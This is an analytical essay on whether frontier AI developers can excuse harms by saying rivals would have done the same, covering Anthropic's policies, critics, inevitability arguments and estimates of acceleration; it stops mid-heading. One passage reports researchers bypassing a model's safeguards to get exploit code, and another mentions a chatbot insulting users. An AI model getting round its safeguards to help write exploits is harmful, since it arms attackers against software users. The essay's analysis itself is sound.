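# Would it have happened anyway? Counterfactual reasoning and responsibility for the harms of faster AI development

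## The claim that the harm would have happened anyway

People who help build a dangerous technology often defend themselves by saying that if they had refused, someone else would soon have done the same work and the same harm would have followed. To judge this defence, called the replacement excuse, one has to reason counterfactually, about what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. The excuse now matters a great deal in the dispute over frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, because some of the people who run these companies also warn that their technology could do enormous damage.

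Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described much of that damage himself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists loss of control over AI systems, misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. In an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he predicts that AI will disrupt half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and worries that vast fortunes could let a small group control government policy. The replacement excuse fits some of these harms better than others. Job losses come from what the whole industry sells, so they would probably change little if one company withdrew. But a terrorist may get help from a particular model because its developer built weak safeguards, and another developer might have built stronger ones.

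### The companies' claim and their critics' charge

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei makes the factual claim behind the excuse, that if one company declines to build the technology, "others will do so nearly as fast". He adds that even if every company in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, recalls that Anthropic's founding rested on the idea that the company could leave the world facing less risk from AI than "if we didn't exist". He calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that rivals can adopt and shares its analyses of risk with the public. Amodei also asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested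 in the practices. He concedes that although the strategy works better for the leading company, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Amodei's claim is bolder than the replacement excuse, because a company that merely filled a place someone else would have filled would leave the risk unchanged, and he holds that Anthropic reduces it.

Anthropic has changed its formal commitments because of a similar argument. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It has since dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July 2026, explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would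 set the pace", and the careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics of the company came together behind *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. The signatories say Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI (AI systems that build better AI systems) could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) remarks that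 the signatories, who include both safety researchers and accelerationists (people who want AI as fast as possible), rarely agree on anything about AI.

The statement contains no estimate of how the world would look without Anthropic. Its signatories object to what the company does and how it presents itself. Two of them go further in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), where the physicist Max Tegmark accuses Anthropic of "driving the race" and Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, accuses it of "kickstarting and accelerating" the pursuit of self-improving AI. One could in principle test these causal claims against the same imagined world that Amodei invokes, but neither Tegmark nor Aguirre tries to describe that world there, and Amodei doesn't quantify it either.

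### The argument in four steps

In full, the replacement excuse runs like this:

1. If I refrain, someone else will soon do the same thing.
2. So my refraining would barely change the harm.
3. People are responsible only for the difference they make.
4. So I am not responsible for the harm.

Amodei does not argue for the conclusion, and his net-risk claim does not need it. The full argument is still worth setting out, because people who hear "others will do so nearly as fast" tend to fill in the remaining steps themselves. The argument also combines empirical and moral steps. Evidence from economics or history could show whether a rival would step in, but whether responsibility depends on making a difference is a moral question that no fact about rivals can settle.

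The prediction that the harm would have happened anyway depends on the counterfactual baseline, which is what would have happened if the actor had not acted. If you drive a colleague to work when she would otherwise have caught the bus, the baseline is that she takes the bus, not that she misses work. The prediction also depends on replaceability, which is how likely someone else would be to do the same thing if the actor refused, and how soon. A supermarket can cover for a sick cashier within the hour, but a village that loses its only doctor may wait a year for another.

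In AI development, whether the harm would have happened anyway depends on the size of the actor. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic because he thought that it and its rival OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic can presumably hire another researcher. If Anthropic closed, a rival would need longer to fill the gap, and if all the leading developers stopped together, the next developer might be far behind. Each company can therefore be right that another would take its place, even though the companies as a group have no such replacement.

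Some critics reject the prediction that the harm would have happened anyway. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable," because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. This is a good reason to think governments could change the outcome, but it gives weaker support to the claim the excuse denies, that a single company could change it by withdrawing.

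Anthropic has written replaceability into its policy. It promises to delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. It therefore applies only when the prediction that someone else will soon do it is plainly false.

**Would refraining barely change the harm?** The quantity at stake is counterfactual impact:

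counterfactual impact = V(world with the act) − V(world without the act)

Here V stands for how good or bad the resulting world is. The value of giving your colleague a lift to work is the twenty minutes she saves over the bus, not the day's wages she would have lost by staying at home. Since nobody knows how either world would go, in practice one averages over the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability. A difference described as "barely" any can then still be large. Suppose a harm would kill ten thousand people, and that after a refusal there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival causes exactly the same harm and a 10 per cent chance that nobody does. The refusal still prevents a tenth of the harm on average, or a thousand deaths.

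Even when a replacement is certain, it may come later. Acceleration means making a capability arrive earlier than it would on the baseline. A road crew that works weekends opens the bridge in March instead of June, although the bridge was coming either way. Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, lists ways the company may be speeding up other developers. They may train their own models on Claude's outputs, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic forbids and tries to prevent. They may learn its methods through leaks or by studying its models. Its commercial success draws investment into the field, and its orders for computing power lead to a larger supply. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, which discusses the company's August report, the AI commentator Mowshowitz adds that people push much harder when they are behind, and sees a large effect of this kind on OpenAI.

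This list weakens the second step of the excuse, because each item is a way a replaceable company can change what happens. It doesn't prove that acceleration does net harm. Anthropic writes that the overall effect "isn't obvious" and gives considerations on both sides, though Amodei now argues that an extra year or two would be worth having.

A replacement may also do the work differently. Amodei writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. If so, swapping one builder for another changes the harm, for better or worse. Defenders of a frontier developer therefore need its capabilities to be easy to replace, so that its absence would not have slowed the dangerous part by much, and its good influence to be hard to replace. Anthropic describes its place at the frontier as a "hard-to-replicate opportunity" to serve the public. Both conditions can hold, since rivals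 might well copy a profitable model quickly and have little reason to invent a costly safety practice, but the evidence that they do is limited. GovAI counts eleven other companies that adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's after it published the first one. This supports the claim of influence, but it doesn't show whether those companies would have written something similar anyway, or how much the frameworks have reduced the danger.

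The answer also depends on the baseline. Amodei compares the actual world with one in which Anthropic does not exist, which counts the company's safety research and its racing together. But the choices Anthropic faces today are whether to train the next model and whether to lead or follow. Compared with a world in which Anthropic keeps its safety research but is in second place, leading could have a negative impact even if the company's existence has a positive one. Amodei grants in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in front. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds that by racing, Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He considers this a poor bargain because he thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate.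 Anthropic's answer is that it can only make safety practices cheap enough for others to copy by working them out inside a competitive company. That supports being near the front, but it is much less clear that it supports being first.

**Does responsibility require making a difference?** Suppose two cooks, each unaware of what the other is doing, both put enough salt in the soup to ruin it. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that several causes were each enough to produce the outcome. Neither cook made a difference, since the other's salt would have ruined the soup anyway. If people are responsible only for the difference they make, nobody is responsible for the ruined soup, which is hard to believe.

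Preemption is a different pattern, in which one cause produces the outcome before a backup cause can. A guest eats the last slice of cake just as another guest is reaching for it. The cake would have been gone either way, but only one of them ate it. A race between AI companies looks more like the cake than the soup. If one company's model helps someone carry out an attack in spring, a rival's model that would have been good enough by autumn had no part in it, even though the rival's progress may show that the attack was coming.

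Both cases count against the third step even if the first two steps are true. They don't show that every contributor to a large harm bears all of the blame for it, or an equal share.

### What "responsible" can mean

"I am not responsible" can answer three separate questions: what should I do now, who caused the harm, and who deserves blame or must pay? A driver who swerves through a garden fence to avoid a child has done the right thing, but he has also caused the damage. He deserves no blame, though he may still owe the owner a new fence. A poisoner whose victim knocks the glass over before drinking has caused no death but deserves a great deal of blame.

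Counterfactual impact, and therefore Amodei's claim about net risk, matters mainly for deciding what to do now. If the claim is correct, it gives Anthropic a reason to carry on. It would not refute the signatories' complaint that the company used its safety reputation to court investors, because a company can lower the total risk and still mislead people about itself. Nor would proof of misleading advertising show that the world would be safer if Anthropic stopped training models.

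A comparison with the alternatives also cannot show that the remaining danger is acceptable. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Anthropic's own rules allow for this possibility. In a "marginal risk analysis", the company argues that the risks from its systems are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. When such an analysis plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires explicit approval from its executives, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It also commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to what others have already made possible.

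In February 2026, Anthropic judged the direct risks from its models to be low, with a caveat about acceleration, and concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society. It did not need the marginal argument to reach that conclusion, but it expected its account of the benefits of staying at the frontier to become "more load-bearing" if the risks rose. The case for continuing would then depend more on Anthropic's own estimate of what other companies would do.

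Amodei writes, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that AI companies should answer for the harms they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, that responsibility should follow fault, and that obeying an AI safety law should not protect a company from being sued. A company could breach this standard of conduct whether or not a competitor was about to do the same, and Amodei does not use his rivals as an excuse. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that AI companies now face lawsuits over loss of control, so courts may soon have to apply a similar standard to the gravest of these harms.

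## Whether the technology would have come without its present builders

The replacement excuse begins with a prediction that someone else will soon do the same thing. When a company uses the excuse, it is predicting what its rivals will do. Those rivals can use the same excuse, which raises the question of what would have happened without any of these companies.

The claim that AI was coming anyway could mean that it would have come eventually, at about the same time, or in much the same form, with the same safeguards. It excuses the present builders only if both the timing and the form would have been much the same. If AI would otherwise have arrived forty years later, many of the people it harms this decade would have escaped that harm. If other builders would have taken more care, some of the harm might never have happened to anyone. Someone can be quite sure that AI would have come eventually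 and still have little idea when or in what form.

### The case for inevitability

The three founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, make the case boldly in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and expect it to arrive at much the same inventions, in a similar order and by similar means, whatever anyone now chooses. Each invention depends on earlier ones (nobody could build a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses), and once those exist, the rewards are large enough that somebody takes the next step.

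Their main evidence is simultaneous discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran one in Britain the next month. On the same day in 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, thought this was "the dominant pattern" in science and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had already published a list of such coincidences in 1922, in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* More recently the legal scholar Mark Lemley argued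 in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that most famous inventors had competitors close behind them.

This is good evidence about these inventors. If Hall had chosen another career, the world would have had the same process in the same year. Without von Ohain, it would still have had a jet engine by the spring of 1937, but a British one instead of a German one, which mattered a good deal to both countries when they went to war in 1939.

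Inventors working independently often produce the same invention at about the same time because they all needed something that had only recently become available. For modern AI, the obvious candidate is cheap computing. Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia that enough computing power to train a model as capable as GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. Without OpenAI, the chips would still have been available to someone else.

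That estimate sets an earliest date. Even the best researchers could not have trained GPT-4 in 2012. But the estimate doesn't show how long the world would have taken after 2020 without the companies trying to build such models, because the two-year lag comes from a world that included OpenAI. The supply of chips also depends on their buyers. Anthropic lists its orders for computing power among the ways it may be speeding up the field.

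Barnett and colleagues also point to civilisations that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, after their peoples had been separated for more than 10,000 years, he found irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army. These parallels are striking evidence that similar developments eventually arrive, but they reveal almost nothing about timing. Spain had guns and ocean-going ships and the Aztecs had neither, and this lag, though small compared with 10,000 years, decided which of them conquered the other.

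People have deliberately held back some technologies, including nuclear power and human cloning. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal and gas do the same job for nearly the same price, and that human cloning has been feasible for only about a generation and would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage. They think the fair test is a technology that offers a large, quick benefit that nothing else can provide, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them. They add that Catholic monarchs failed to contain the printing press, that smugglers defeated Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and that American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

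In the last three cases somebody already had the technology and governments were trying to stop it spreading. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation prevents innovation much more easily than it prevents proliferation, because someone copying a technology already has the designs and can see that it works. The essay adds that countries that break international rules don't usually attract innovators. If this is right, Amodei's warning that authoritarian countries would keep going is much stronger once the leading companies have shown them what to build than it is for a world in which those companies never started.

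Barnett and colleagues grant that people can delay a technology or regulate its use, and deny only that people can forgo it altogether. Their essay ends by asking readers to help "accelerate the inevitable" by applying for a job at Mechanize. If a few more engineers can bring full automation forward, then engineers who refuse can presumably delay it, at least a little. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit makes the more basic objection that their argument leaves out the possibility of humanity getting better at acting together, which could allow it to choose which technologies to develop.

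### Technologies that people left alone

Grace (2022) writes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Some of Grace's examples involve deliberate caution. The US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s until the 2000s. The example most relevant to timing is penicillin, which nobody opposed. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone, yet nobody made a serious effort to turn the discovery into a drug until 1939. Penicillin did come eventually, as a determinist would expect, but the enormous need for it did not make anyone start sooner.

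The research group AI Impacts has looked for technologies that people didn't pursue despite a strong incentive to do so. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group.

One example is geoengineering, which here means cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in avoided warming, for a thousandth of the cost. Yet climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented even small experiments. The governments that stand to gain most say that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but that is partly because of the opposition to experiments. For decades researchers barely wrote about the subject. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the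 number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. So a fairly small scientific community kept a cheap and potentially very valuable technology off the agenda until one prestigious member put it back on.

Nuclear power shows how one delay can cause further delay. At first, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost of the next plants by a steady fraction, as happens with most new technologies. From about 1970, public opposition and safety rules raised construction costs, tenfold in the United States. Utilities therefore built fewer plants, engineers learned less about building them cheaply, and the plants stayed expensive. France kept building while Italy banned nuclear power, so physics and the price of coal alone can't have determined whether countries built plants.

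The third case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that going without them led to 100,000 to a million deaths and cost at least $1 trillion. Nobody ran one for covid until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts thinks this is partly because we blame regulators and ethics boards if they approve something that goes wrong but give them little credit if it goes well.

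The obvious objection is that the technologies people held back from were less profitable than AI, or at least that their developers would have captured little of the value. Cooling the planet would benefit everyone without making any particular company rich, and Pfizer would not have earned much more by selling its vaccine a month sooner. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its own cases, because it can't tell whether the people who held back were giving up roughly $10 billion or $1 trillion. It expects AI companies to capture the value of their product more easily than the owners of a nuclear plant could. It also notes that a taboo works best on a young field, whereas many people have already staked their careers on AI. Enforcement would be harder too, it adds, because inspectors can recognise a half-built reactor much more easily than a data centre training a dangerous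 model.

I think this objection is strong for 2026 and a good deal weaker for 2015.

Whether AI would have come without its present builders depends on when one imagines them leaving. If they vanished now, investors would know what to fund, because companies already sell AI on a huge scale. Before anyone had sold a chatbot, a language model looked more like Fleming's mould, a curiosity with an uncertain payoff.

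Grace also questions whether the incentive exists. If a superintelligent system would probably destroy the people who switched it on, it is worthless to them, and no one has an economic incentive to build it. Grace admits that someone might still build it by mistake, or because the glory would come before the harm. On this view, much of the pressure to build comes from people's beliefs about the danger, which could change.

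### What the lists leave out

A list of simultaneous inventions contains only things that somebody invented. Suppose a hundred inventions all became possible in 1900. By 1910, forty of them have several independent inventors, twenty have one each, and forty have none. A historian who studies the sixty finished inventions will find that two-thirds had more than one inventor, and may conclude that inventions arrive once they become possible, even though forty of the hundred did not.

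A technology can go undeveloped long after it becomes possible. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas notes that weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. Investors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas also lists weapons that governments considered and dropped, including radiological "death dust" and a nuclear bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. He suspects that we underestimate how often restraint happens, because we remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed better than the abandoned projects.

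Some abandoned projects would never have worked, so a researcher looking for restraint can also make the opposite error and mistake a dead end for a wise decision. Maas accepts that governments dropped some of these projects because they seemed unworkable or too expensive, and warns that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. For example, AI earns money at intermediate stages, and no single institution controls it.

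Several companies now have similar AI models, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that the technology would have come without its present builders. Hall and Héroult invented the same aluminium smelting process without knowing of each other, whereas AI companies study each other's products, hire each other's staff and invest in whatever has just worked for a competitor. Their models may therefore be similar because one company made a discovery and the others copied it, rather than because each made it independently.

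Some critics of the companies argue that a handful of researchers did the decisive work on language models when the approach was unpopular. They often name Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. They also doubt that others would have invested heavily in models that reason at length before answering if OpenAI had not first shown how well it worked. These claims can't be tested. Cheap computing would have led somebody to try the approach sooner or later, but the wait could have been long. Maas reports that neural networks, the technology behind today's models, may have been delayed by decades because early funding and hardware favoured a rival approach based on hand-written symbols and rules.

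### The same technology in another form

In the 1900s electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars. Maas attributes their decline partly to fashion, since buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Cars would have become common either way, but which kind prevailed greatly affected the air people breathed for the next hundred years.

*Are Technologies Inevitable?* explains that an early lead can last because success attracts investment, which brings more success. It also explains that the lead may not matter much, because useful designs may be few and inventors may be able to reach them by many routes. Aluminium smelting seems to fit this second pattern. Safeguards seem less likely to fit it, because they depend on what a builder is willing to pay for and what customers and governments will tolerate.

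In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions: Fable 5 for the general public, with strong safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners, with fewer. The two versions were equally capable, but they differed greatly in how much help a malicious user could get from them. Even if another developer would have trained an equally capable model that month, it might not have split the release this way.

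In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago accepts that people cannot simply switch technology off, but argues against Mechanize that they can choose its direction by developing some technologies before others. Nuclear weapons are a partial precedent. Barnett and colleagues are right that several states built the bomb, but according to Maas, states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. The level of danger would have been very different if thirty states had acquired the same technology.

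### The withdrawal of June 2026

Governments have more power over the technology than any company, and the US government used some of it in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the government used export-control powers to order the company to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government let some American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

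The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic thought the reaction excessive. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer. The complaint may be fair, but in making it Anthropic in effect admits that a government could halt those releases.

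The public lost access to the models for nineteen days. The order probably did less to slow AI development, since it did not forbid Anthropic to train new models, though some of the work may have been hindered because foreign employees lost access. It had a clearer effect on safeguards. Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and quick warnings about serious misuse. According to The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

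Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about how far this power extends. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Just Security points out that the order creates no compulsory licence, and that the courts would quickly block one that had no basis in statute. But Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". In support of their view, a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best product overnight has a strong reason to show the government its own models.

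The order could not remove the capability that had prompted it. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, some much weaker than Fable 5, and reports that all eight could write the same exploit. One was Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, which the order to Anthropic did not cover. Isaac Harris, director of the nonprofit Frontier Security Institute, told reporters that there was "still a question mark" over how Washington would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer guardrails.

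## How much sooner AI comes because of one company or discovery

Even if someone else would have built the same technology, they might have built it later. To estimate how much sooner AI comes because of one company or discovery, one can work through four steps:

1. Name the act, such as publishing a method, releasing a product or founding a company.
2. Estimate when the next actor would have done the same thing.
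3. Add the time saved because the act drew money and attention into the field.
4. Subtract whatever later progress would have made up anyway.

Suppose a laboratory publishes a training method in January that another laboratory would have found in July. The publicity also attracts investors, whose money speeds up the rest of the field, including the building of data centres, by a month. Advanced AI needs data centres that would otherwise have taken another three years to build, and by then everyone would have had the method either way. Publishing six months early therefore makes advanced AI arrive only one month sooner, because of the extra investment.

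### The dispute over RLHF and ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had trained the chatbot partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Researchers who worried about AI safety had helped develop the method because they wanted models to do what people intend. After ChatGPT's success, some of their colleagues suspected that these researchers had sped up AI development.

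Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, defended the work in an essay that Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) quotes. Christiano argued that RLHF did not yet matter much commercially, because developers could do nearly as well with imitation learning, training a model on examples of good answers. He added that as RLHF became more valuable, it also became more certain that somebody would use it. He expected safety researchers' work to account for only a small part of total progress, because there are few of them and they aren't trying to speed up AI.

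One critic replied in the comments that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of added investment in AI, because it had raised OpenAI's valuation and started a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic credited most of this to RLHF, since OpenAI had long had GPT-3, an earlier language model, without making anything as popular from it. The critic added that Anthropic was the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had set up RLHF, and many of its staff came from OpenAI.

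Christiano answered that John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without help from safety researchers. The critic found this unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety, and might have dropped the method if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. An unconnected team using RLHF would have been better evidence. Hall and Héroult, for example, separately invented the same process for smelting aluminium, which is good evidence that its invention did not depend on either of them.

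They also disagreed about how much RLHF had improved the product. OpenAI had recently offered two versions of a similar model, one trained with RLHF and the other mainly on examples of good answers, and Christiano thought the difference was modest. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot began insulting its users. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the critic concluded that nobody could build a viable business on a chatbot trained without it. Neither comparison settles much, because OpenAI's two versions may also have differed in their training data, and the claim about Bing was only a guess.

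### Turning dollars into weeks

The size of an investment isn't enough to estimate how much sooner AI comes. Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable. He then learned that the critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including big technology companies' spending on their own projects. An extra $10 billion would increase that total by 2 to 5 per cent, which Christiano was happy to accept. He guessed that this would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can) one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if the extra money came in a single year.

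Christiano gave no formula, but a simple one produces similar numbers. Suppose AGI arrives once yearly investment reaches a certain level, and investment doubles every year. If something permanently raises investment by a fraction x, then

years saved = log₂(1 + x)

A 5 per cent increase in investment brings AI forward by 0.07 years, or a little under four weeks, and a 2 per cent increase brings it forward by about ten days. If investment triples every year instead, the 5 per cent increase saves only a little over two weeks. Extra money saves less time in a fast-growing field because the field would soon have had that much money anyway.

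The result also depends heavily on the figure used for total investment. Another commenter thought the critic's total was too high and guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion between them. An extra $10 billion would then be a 20 per cent increase, and the same formula would give a speedup of nearly fourteen weeks. But the critic had checked the $10 billion against the larger total, and might have lowered it too if the total were smaller.

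Taking everything into account, Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, AGI would have come one to four weeks later. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. The critic thought that money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does, and saw a small chance that the release had made the race between companies far more intense.

Christiano's range seems more plausible for ChatGPT's release alone. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT, and Christiano expected that GPT-4 would have shown the public what language models could do even without ChatGPT. If so, ChatGPT brought public attention forward by at most fifteen weeks. It probably brought AGI forward by less, since researchers inside the companies would have kept working in the meantime. The speedup could reach the top of the critic's range only if ChatGPT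 had a lasting effect, such as a race that stayed fiercer even after GPT-4 came out.

Both ranges describe the release of ChatGPT, not the research on RLHF. Christiano thought the strongest criticism of safety researchers was that they had helped to train language models at all. When someone suggested that RLHF must have been neutral if others would have developed it anyway, he replied that the main effect of most work in science and engineering is to make things happen sooner.

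### Do small accelerations grow?

Conjecture, an AI safety company, thought Christiano was too confident that someone else would soon have done the same work. When few people work at the frontier, even an easy idea can go unused for a long time. Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to reason step by step before it answers. For a few years, hardly anyone outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text-based adventure game, knew the trick. Once it became widely known, laboratories began training models to reason this way, which made them considerably more capable.

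Conjecture also argues that a small step taken early can bring catastrophe significantly closer, because progress is exponential for a while. This is less convincing, because under exponential growth a small early gain in AI capability brings a dangerous level closer by a fixed amount of time. For comparison, someone who puts £1,100 into a savings account at 10 per cent annual interest reaches every target one year sooner than someone who puts in £1,000, even though the difference in pounds keeps growing. An early gain in AI capability has a larger effect only if it also raises the rate of growth, for instance because better AI speeds up AI research.

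Conjecture makes a stronger argument when it warns that small accelerations add up. If fifty researchers each bring AGI forward by a week and their effects don't overlap, together they bring it forward by almost a year. Conjecture also points out that investors and journals reward people for advancing capabilities, so people will find plausible arguments for doing so whether or not the arguments are right. It would therefore accept only an overwhelming case for advancing them. These incentives are a good reason to scrutinize low estimates of acceleration from people who did the work, including Christiano, but they don't show that his estimate was too low.

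### An estimate for Anthropic

In mid-2023 a commenter on another essay estimated that over about nine months Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI three to five months closer, mostly because the commenter thought OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without Anthropic. Google was not yet a serious competitor, so without Anthropic OpenAI could have moved more slowly. Instead it had to match a new Anthropic model that could take in 100,000 tokens (roughly 75,000 words) at once. If OpenAI would have released both products on the same dates anyway, most of the estimated speedup did not happen.

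The essay's author objected that releasing a product three months early is very different from bringing advanced AI three months closer. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, its researchers would have kept working. The companies doing most of the work already had plenty of money, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it appeared. Governments would also have started paying attention later, which would have cancelled some of the benefit of the delay.

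The commenter replied that three months was, if anything, too low, because an early release attracts talent, money and chip orders, which lead to further progress. But nearly all of these would have come anyway before advanced AI arrived. As with the savings account, moving each of them forward by three months brings advanced AI forward by three months at most, unless the growth rate also changes.

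The essay's author worried more about acceleration in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, than after the world had noticed language models. A company's effect on how soon AI comes can therefore be much smaller one year than it was the year before.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers now measure how long followers take to match the leading models, which seems to offer firmer evidence about replacement. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a score that combines many tests to compare closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The gap grows to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the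 model it is catching up with. An earlier Epoch AI study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average gap of three months.

Epoch AI warns that its figure may be too low, because the developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively for public tests and the leading companies don't release everything they have. *How far behind are open models?* supports the first reason. It found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

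The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026 for hacking and other cyber skills, and at about seven for reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a cyber gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier tests.

All of these figures measure how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is today. But the replacement excuse depends on how long the follower will take to match what the leader has just built. The blogger scaling01 calculated both gaps in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot announced its open model Kimi K3. Kimi K3 was about as capable as the best American models of 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. But Anthropic had announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. If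 past trends continued, Moonshot and its Chinese rival Z.AI would each match it almost nine months after that announcement.

The gaps between the leaders are much smaller. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 158 on Epoch AI's scale. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released two months earlier, scored 157, a difference well within the margin of error. If OpenAI had never released GPT-5.5, its customers could have used the Google model already on sale, but they would have had to wait for the followers if all the leading American companies had stopped.

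### Followers copy leaders

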